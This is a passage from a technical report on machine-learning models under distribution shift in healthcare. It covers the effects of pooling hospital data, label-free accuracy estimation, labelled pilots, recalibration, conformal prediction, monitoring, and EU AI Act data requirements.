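Suppose ten findings each have a coefficient of 1 in training, and six keep their effect in the target while four lose it, so the ratio is 0.6. The error falls from 6 with no data to 4 with unlimited data, so more data helps. If only four keep their effect, the error rises from 4 to 6, and each added patient moves the model further from the right answer.

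In this model, the amount of noise in the outcomes doesn't affect the threshold. If all the coefficients shrink by the same factor, more data helps only if they stay above half their original size. With the best penalty for the training population, the error on the target either keeps falling or keeps rising as more data is added.

When some inputs vary more than others, the error on the target population can change direction as the training set grows. A model needs more data to learn the effects of inputs that vary little. If those effects differ in the target population, the error can fall at first and rise later. If the effects of highly variable inputs differ instead, the error can rise first and then fall. An error curve based on small samples may therefore show a trend that reverses with more data.

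Nguyen and colleagues found similar behaviour in trained models. They gave a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, examples of a linear relation in its input, then had it make a prediction under a changed relation. Its errors closely matched the theory, and more examples made its predictions worse when the change was large. They also trained simple classifiers on 10,000 to 60,000 images of digits or clothing and scrambled some of the features in the test images. When few features remained intact, the classifiers trained on more images were less accurate.

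### When a second hospital introduces a shortcut

Adding a cohort can create an unstable feature that neither the existing data nor the new data has on its own. In the pneumonia study, for example, pooling data from two hospitals with different pneumonia prevalences made the hospital a predictor of pneumonia.

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how often this does harm. They used four public collections of chest X-rays and nine labels, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart. For each label and each ordered pair of hospitals, they compared a model trained on the first hospital's data with one trained on data from both. They tested both models on four groups, the sick and healthy patients at each hospital, and recorded each model's accuracy on its worst group.

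Adding the second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test patients came from the same two hospitals and were therefore all within the hull once both were included. When Compton and colleagues kept the total number of images the same, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons, so part of the usual benefit of adding a hospital came from having more images.

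To look for the cause, they divided the patients by whether a rule based only on the hospital would classify them correctly. Such a rule is right only about sick patients at the hospital with more disease and healthy patients at the other. In 37 of the 47 comparisons with a loss, accuracy rose for the patients the rule gets right and fell for the rest.

The decision threshold may also have contributed. Losses were more common when the added hospital had a smaller share of sick patients. Adding data from such a hospital tends to lower the predicted risks, so a model with an unchanged threshold will miss more sick patients. Before rejecting the new data, a team should therefore check whether a new threshold restores the lost accuracy.

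The effect also depended on the disease. Adding data from another hospital almost always helped models detect enlarged hearts but seldom helped with pneumonia, although the prevalence of both varied a lot between hospitals. Pneumonia is harder to detect on an X-ray, so models may rely more on signs of which hospital the image came from.

Compton and colleagues found that discarding images until the disease was equally common at each hospital often helped, but in some cases the balanced model was worse than one trained on a single hospital or on the full pool. Balancing leaves less data for training, and it removes only the correlation between hospital and disease. A model may still combine signs of the hospital with signs of the disease in ways that fail at other hospitals.

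Added data can also compete with existing data for a model's capacity. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) analyses a simplified model that can learn only a limited number of patterns from several sources. Giving one source a larger share of the training mixture can leave less capacity for the others, even if no shortcut is involved. A larger model would ease this problem, but not one caused by conflicting relations.

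### Matching the target's proportions

Once a team has chosen its cohorts, it must decide how many records to collect from each. Copying the target population's proportions is rarely the best choice, even when the team knows them. *Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an exam that is 90% European history and 10% Chinese history. A student has 100 hours to study, and the error rate on each topic is 1 divided by the hours spent on it.

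| Hours on European / Chinese history | Error on European history | Error on Chinese history | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 1.11% | 10% | 0.9 × 1.11% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.0% |
| 75 / 25 | 1.33% | 4% | 0.9 × 1.33% + 0.1 × 4% = 1.6% |

The first hours of study on a topic help the most. Moving 15 hours from European to Chinese history barely affects the score on European history but cuts the error on Chinese history by more than half. The same reasoning applies when a hospital needs to recruit patients of both common and rare kinds.

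Suppose the error on each group falls as 1/n^α, where n is the number of records from that group, and the groups are otherwise equally hard. Then the best share for a group is proportional to its share of the target raised to the power 1/(α + 1). In the exam, α is 1, so the shares are proportional to the square roots of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives 3 to 1. When learning is slower, with α = 1/2, the best split is about 81 to 19, and the overall error falls only from 12.65% to 12.29%.

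Medvedev and colleagues also prove a more general result for three or more groups that a model learns independently. If the amount of data affects at least one group's error, matching the target mixture is suboptimal for almost every target mixture. The exceptions include simple symmetric cases, such as equally common groups that are equally hard to learn.

In a test of this idea, a small language model had to apply 10 to 50 functions in a row, some of which were much more common than others. Replacing 30% of the training data with single-function examples, in which every function was equally common, let the model reach the same error with less than half as much data.

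The calculation assumes that records from every group cost the same and that the team knows roughly how fast each group's error falls as it adds data. It also assumes that changing the proportions doesn't create a shortcut. If a team recruits extra patients from a rare group at a hospital where most of them are sick, the model may learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease.

### Does web-scale pretraining settle the matter?

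A team can also start from a model that someone else has pretrained on a huge collection of web data. If that collection contains most populations, choosing cohorts might matter much less. Much of the evidence for this came from CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions. CLIP did well on drawings and paintings of objects, where earlier models trained mostly on photographs did poorly.

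But CLIP's training data also contained drawings and paintings. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) hand-labelled 19,000 images from a web collection and used most of them to train a classifier that separates photographs from artistic renditions. They applied it to the about 200 million images left after removing near-duplicates and found that at least 7.9%, or about 16 million, were renditions. The corresponding figure for ImageNet, the collection of photographs behind many earlier models, was 0.4%.

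An earlier study removed images that closely resembled the test images from CLIP's training data and found that CLIP still did well. But at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, such as drawings and paintings, so CLIP had still trained on that style. Mayilvahanan and colleagues instead trained CLIP on 57 million images that their classifier had identified as photographs, and it did noticeably worse on renditions. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle a new population had come from training on that population.

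Having similar images in the pretraining data isn't enough either. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2025) matched each test image in five benchmarks to its most similar pretraining image. The similarity between the two only weakly predicted whether a model would classify the test image correctly after further training on other cohorts.

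A better guide was how close the pretrained model had already placed the image to its correct label. Teterwak and colleagues call this alignment and used it to divide the test images into two sets:

| Method | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood, a method that keeps the model close to its pretrained version | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes the target population | 91.0% | 75.8% |

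Some of the difference arises because the poorly aligned images are harder, often showing a small object in a cluttered scene. Even a model trained on the target population did worse on them. But CLIPood fell short of that model by 6 points on the well-aligned images and by 19 points on the poorly aligned ones. On poorly aligned pictures from wildlife cameras, CLIPood scored 19.9%, while the model trained on the target cameras scored 83.2%. The pictures therefore contained enough information to classify most of them, but CLIPood had not learned to use it from its pretraining or from the other cameras' pictures.

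Pretraining also didn't solve the problem of large rotations. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, pretraining greatly reduced the error at 135° when there were few training images. The error rose again as they added more images at 0° and 60°, though it stayed below that of a network without pretraining.

The two 2025 studies used CLIP-type models, so we can't infer from their figures how a frontier model of 2026 performs across languages, regions or groups of patients. A team that builds on such a model should measure its accuracy separately for each group it will serve, and compare it with that of a model trained on local data where one exists. The model may also need local knowledge that it can't learn from images and captions on the web, such as Mount Sinai's looser standard for labelling pneumonia.

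## Decide whether to deploy, adapt or decline

A hospital that contributed no data can use the model as it is, adapt it to local patients, or decline it. Results on held-out cohorts show how much performance varies between hospitals, but not how well the model will perform at this one. The hospital can most easily get further evidence from its own unlabelled records.

### Estimate accuracy without labels

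A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it chooses. Average confidence is a poor estimate of accuracy because neural networks tend to be overconfident, especially on unfamiliar populations. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC) instead. The team chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of held-back training cases below it equals the model's error rate on those cases. The share of target cases below the same threshold is the estimated error rate on the target population. For example, if the model gets 10% of held-back cases wrong and 10% of them have confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 18% of target cases fall below it, the estimated accuracy on the target population is 82%.

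ATC can work even when a shortcut stops working. Suppose the strength of a stable finding is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a shortcut marker adds 0.4 to the model's score for the right label when it agrees with that label and subtracts 0.4 when it conflicts. The model then gets 40% of conflicting cases wrong, those with a finding below 0.4, and no agreeing cases. With a threshold 0.2 from the decision boundary, ATC also counts 40% of conflicting cases as errors, those with findings between 0.2 and 0.6, and no agreeing cases. Its estimated error is therefore correct whether 10% of cases conflict (4% error) or 90% do (36% error).

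But the threshold does not identify which patients the model gets wrong. Conflicting cases with findings below 0.2 are above the threshold, but the model still gets them wrong. If findings in the target only go up to 0.5, the model gets 80% of conflicting cases wrong, but only 60% are below the threshold, so ATC overestimates accuracy.

In experiments by Garg and colleagues, the estimates were typically within 6 points of the true accuracy. On four benchmarks built to test targets with subpopulations absent from training, the average error was 4 to 10 points for familiar subpopulations and 7 to 18 points for new ones. The method is therefore least reliable when the target includes new groups, which is also when a hospital most needs a good estimate.

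Accuracy may also be the wrong quantity to estimate. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, describe MOVAL, which calibrates confidence separately for each predicted class and can estimate sensitivity, the share of true cases that a model finds. Averaged over three image classification tasks, including skin lesions photographed at seven other institutions, its best version's estimates were off by 3.1 points for accuracy and 15.8 points for sensitivity. A sensitivity error that large could hide a serious failure to find sick patients. Li and colleagues advise users to confirm that the labelling standard and the patient population haven't changed, and to check a small labelled sample if the shift may be severe.

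Reweighting makes different assumptions. Entropic Projection Alignment, the method by Amoukou and colleagues mentioned earlier, gives each labelled training case a weight proportional to

exp(ξ_1 φ_1(x) + ... + ξ_k φ_k(x)),

where φ_1 to φ_k are the features to match, such as whether a patient's age is in a certain range. The method chooses the numbers ξ so that the weighted averages of these features equal the target's, while keeping the weights as close to equal as possible. The weighted error rate is then the estimate. As noted earlier, an exact match is possible only if the target's averages lie in the convex hull of the training cases' features.

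The estimate can also be wrong even when the averages match exactly. Suppose a model has an error rate of 40% on patients who have both diabetes and kidney disease and 5% on everyone else. Each disease affects half the patients in both populations, but the two are independent in training and always occur together in the target. Because the averages already match, the estimate is 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 5% = 13.75%, while the true error rate is 22.5%. Amoukou and colleagues also match the distribution of the model's predictions, which may reveal such a difference but isn't guaranteed to.

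When they created shifts by splitting datasets on one input, their method detected 76.5% of the shifts that raised the error and wrongly flagged 5.6% of those that didn't. Its estimates were off by about 1 point, and by 3 to 6 points when label frequencies also changed.

### Why no label-free method detects every concept shift

A method that uses only unlabeled inputs can't detect that every label has been reversed. The reversal would lower a yes-or-no classifier's accuracy from 90% to 10%, but the method would give the same estimate with or without it, and so would be wrong by at least 40 points in one case. Garg and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy on the target population can be determined only if the assumptions about the shift determine P(Y|X) in that population.

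Even the choice between two ordinary assumptions can change the estimated error rate. For example, a finding might occur in 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, and a model might classify patients as sick if they have it. When prevalence is 20%, the finding is present in 26% of patients, and the model's error rate is 10%. At the target hospital, 50% of patients have the finding, and these unlabelled data fit label shift and covariate shift equally well. Under label shift, prevalence must have risen to 50%, and the error rate is still 10%. Under covariate shift, 31% of patients with the finding are healthy, as before, and the error rate is 16.7%.

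A poor estimate is a reason to stop or investigate before anyone pays for labels, but deployment needs more evidence than a good estimate.

### Run a labelled pilot

A labelled pilot measures performance directly. The hospital runs the model on a random or consecutive sample of its own patients, without showing the predictions to the staff who treat those patients or assign the labels. If the treating staff saw the predictions, a correct warning could lead to treatment that prevents the predicted outcome, and the warning would count as an error.

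If the model is correct for a share p of n pilot patients, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

With 200 patients and an accuracy of 85%, this is about 5 points either way. For a subgroup of 40 patients with the same accuracy, it is 11 points. If 10% of the 200 patients are sick, a sensitivity of 85% has an interval of nearly 16 points either way, because it depends on only 20 people. Getting that down to 5 points would take 196 sick patients, or about 1,960 patients in all. (For small groups or shares near 100%, a Wilson interval is more reliable than this formula.)

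The hospital should base the size of the pilot on the decision it has to make. Suppose it requires the lower end of the interval for accuracy to be above 80%, and the true accuracy is 85%. With 200 patients in the pilot, the model would pass only about half the time, and raising that chance to 80% takes about 420 patients. The hospital should do the same calculation for sensitivity and for each group that matters, then use the largest sample size.

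When the disease is rare, the hospital can label fewer patients by checking everyone the model flags and a random tenth of the rest. Each patient in that tenth then counts ten times in the estimates. A few missed cases among them can change the estimated sensitivity a lot, so its confidence interval has to account for the weights.

### Adapt with few labels

If the model fails the pilot, the kind of failure suggests how much to change. Recalibration changes the predicted risks but not their order. It replaces each patient's log-odds with

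a + b × (old log-odds),

and fits a and b to the pilot labels, with b positive. Fixing b at 1 multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, which is the right correction when only prevalence has changed.

In the sepsis example in *Covariate shift*, the linear model predicted an average risk of 3.0% in the target population, where the true rate was 5.0%. Recalibration could correct the average, but the AUROC would remain at 0.50, which means the model would still rank patients no better than chance.

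Refitting the last layer can change the ranking. The team keeps the network's learned features and fits new weights for combining them, which can help if the features contain the right information but the model relies on a shortcut. The new weights can overfit, because a last layer with 512 inputs can generally classify 200 pilot cases perfectly even if the labels are random. The team therefore needs a penalty that keeps the new weights close to the old ones.

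Retraining the whole model needs the most labels. It makes sense when the existing features miss something important, or when a new input, such as the type of scanner, explains why the relation between inputs and labels differs. Amoukou and colleagues compared adaptation with and without target labels and found that the labels helped far more when something besides the inputs had changed. In the most harmful group of shifts created by dividing data on one input, their label-free method improved the model by 24.5%, and training on labelled target cases improved it by 26.6%. When they also changed how common each label was, the figures were 6.2% and 49.7%.

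As with held-out cohorts, the team can't test the model on the cases used to adapt it. The simplest solution is to adapt on half of the pilot cases and keep the other half unseen until a single test at the end. When labels are few, cross-validation wastes fewer of them. The team divides the patients into five parts, adapts the model on four and tests it on the fifth, rotating until each part has been the test set. Each round repeats the entire adaptation, including any choice between recalibrating and refitting.

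### Prediction sets under covariate shift

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of labels that contains the right one for a chosen share of patients, such as 90%. Li and colleagues point out that this goal differs from estimating how well a model performs.

The method needs labelled calibration cases that the model was not trained on. Each case's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to its true label, so a high score means the model did badly. With 100 calibration cases, the threshold is the 91st lowest score. A new patient's set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.6, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 40%.

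Standard conformal prediction works if the calibration cases and the new patients come from the same population. Under covariate shift, weighted conformal prediction weights each calibration case by its density ratio. Suppose 80 of the 100 calibration patients are young and have weight 0.5, and 20 are old and have weight 3. Four young and five old patients score above the unweighted cutoff of 0.6. They are 9% of the cases but 17% of the weight, so unweighted sets would miss the right label for about 17% of target patients.

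If two young and two old patients have scores above 0.8, their total weight is 7 out of 100. The method also counts the new patient's own weight as if it were above the threshold. This raises the total to at most 10 out of 103, so a threshold of 0.8 is high enough. However, this threshold produces larger sets. A patient with a 70% probability of pneumonia now gets both "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", because both have a probability of at least 20%.

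The guarantee requires correct density ratios, overlap between the populations and an unchanged relation between inputs and label. Some failures are visible without labels. With a target of 90%, if a new patient's weight is more than a tenth of the total, the set has to include every label, which makes it clear that the model can't help. Detecting a concept shift takes labels, because the sets may stay small while they miss the right label too often. The hospital should therefore count how many sets contain the right label in the pilot. With 200 patients, about 172 to 188 sets should contain it, and 165 would be a clear sign of trouble.

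The 90% is also an average over patients. If two-thirds of patients are young, the sets could be right for 95% of young patients and only 80% of old ones and still meet the target.

### Let the model abstain

A model can also return no prediction for a patient, who then goes through the usual process. It might abstain when the prediction set contains both labels, when confidence is low, or when the classifier that separates target from training records scores the patient's record as unlike the training records.

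Suppose a model would be 85% accurate if it made a prediction for every patient, but it abstains on a fifth of them. If it would have been 60% accurate on that fifth, its accuracy on the rest is (85 − 0.2 × 60) / 0.8, or about 91%. If it would have been 85% accurate on that fifth, abstaining leaves its accuracy at 85%.

Abstention works only if the signal that triggers it identifies patients whom the model is likely to get wrong. A shortcut can undermine this by making the model confident in wrong answers. If the error rate in the pilot is no lower among patients the model answers for than among those it abstains on, the signal has failed. The hospital should also check which patients go without an answer and whether staff have time for them, because a model that abstains on nearly every patient from one group is effectively unavailable to that group.

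### Monitor after deployment

A pilot describes the population only at the time it runs. Patients, machines and treatments change afterwards, and labels for recent patients may not arrive for weeks or months. Teams often track the input distribution in the meantime, but *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) notes that such measures are only weakly related to performance loss.

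They also show why the source of a change matters. They used importance weighting to estimate the F1 score of a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. When they gave less active users a larger share of the data, the estimate was off by 0.01. When they simulated a database fault that set half the users' activity to zero, it was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming that nothing had changed. In the old data, zero activity meant that a user had lost interest, but after the fault it often meant only that the record was missing.

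If a broken connection recorded a hospital's missing lab results as normal, retraining the model on those records would be the wrong response. Leest and colleagues propose reproducing the fault in labelled reference data to measure how much it harms the model. This helps engineers decide which fault to repair first, but it works only for faults they can observe.

Monitoring should combine daily checks for missing or unusual inputs with labels collected regularly for a random sample of patients. The input checks can miss a concept shift entirely, and the label checks detect it late. Frequent testing also causes false alarms. If the chance of a false alarm is 5% each month, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%.

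### One hospital from start to finish

This example and its figures are invented. A regional hospital wants a model to flag likely pneumonia on emergency chest X-rays so that radiologists read those images first. They will still read every image. The developers trained the model at three city hospitals, and its accuracy on held-out cohorts was 83% to 88%.

Before collecting labels, the hospital sets two requirements. The lower end of the 95% interval must be above 75% for the share of pneumonia cases that the model flags, and above 70% for the share of patients without pneumonia that it doesn't flag.

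It then compares 2,000 recent X-rays with the training data. The X-rays are further from the nearest mixture than any held-out cohort was, though with three cohorts this would happen one time in four even if all four hospitals were alike. More usefully, the classifier picks out 300 images from a type of portable machine that none of the training hospitals used. Density ratios don't help with these images because the training data has nothing like them. ATC estimates an accuracy of 86% overall and 84% on the portable images.

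The hospital labels 600 new patients and sets aside a random half. In the other half, the model is correct for 220 of the 255 patients X-rayed on fixed machines (86%) but only 27 of the 45 X-rayed on portable ones (60%, with an interval from 45% to 73%). The label-free estimate was about right for the fixed machines but far too high for the portable ones.

On the fixed machines, the average predicted risk is 18%, but 30% of patients have pneumonia. The model ranks these patients well, so the hospital recalibrates it by multiplying every patient's predicted odds by 2.6. It still flags patients with a risk of at least 50%, which now includes anyone whose original prediction was at least 28%. On the portable machines, the model barely ranks sick patients above healthy ones, and 45 images are too few to refit it, so the hospital decides that the model should abstain on images from those machines.

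It then opens the locked half, which contains 250 patients from fixed machines:

| Fixed machines, locked half | Original model | Recalibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia cases flagged | 54 of 75 (72%) | 66 of 75 (88%) |
| Other patients not flagged | 157 of 175 (90%) | 147 of 175 (84%) |
| Accuracy | 84.4% | 85.2% |

Accuracy hardly changes, but the recalibrated model flags 12 more pneumonia cases and raises 10 more false alarms. Its intervals are 79% to 94% for pneumonia cases and 78% to 89% for other patients, so unlike the original model, it meets both requirements.

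The hospital deploys the recalibrated model on the fixed machines and declines to use it on the portable ones, where radiologists keep reading X-rays in the existing order. Radiologists would still have read the X-rays of the nine patients the model missed in the test, which limits the harm. If the hospital had wanted the model to replace radiologists' readings and required it to find at least 90% of pneumonia cases, the same results would have been a reason to decline altogether.

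Each month, staff label randomly chosen patients from the fixed machines until they have 30 with pneumonia, and suspend the model if it missed eight or more of them. If the model still finds 88% of cases, this rule wrongly suspends it in about 2% of months. If it finds only 70%, the rule has a 72% chance of suspending it in any one month. The hospital also labels portable images to try refitting later, and checks daily for new machines and missing images.

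### Training data under the EU AI Act

The amended text of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative, including of the people on whom the system will be used. Paragraph 4 requires the data to take into account the particular "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, as far as the system's purpose requires. Combined datasets can meet the representativeness standard, so no single cohort has to match the target population. The article sets no maximum distance from the training data and no minimum accuracy at a new site.

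Developers must also identify gaps in the data, such as the missing portable machines in the invented example, and how to address them. The European Commission's *Article 42* presumes that a system meets paragraph 4 if its developers trained and tested it on data reflecting the setting of use. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system, such as the hospital, to monitor it and, where they control the input data, to ensure that those data are relevant and sufficiently representative.

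These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that AI-enabled medical devices fall under the later date. The amended Act also allows the Commission to limit requirements such as Article 10 where a product's own safety law gives equivalent protection. Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally must comply only if their design changes significantly after it, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.
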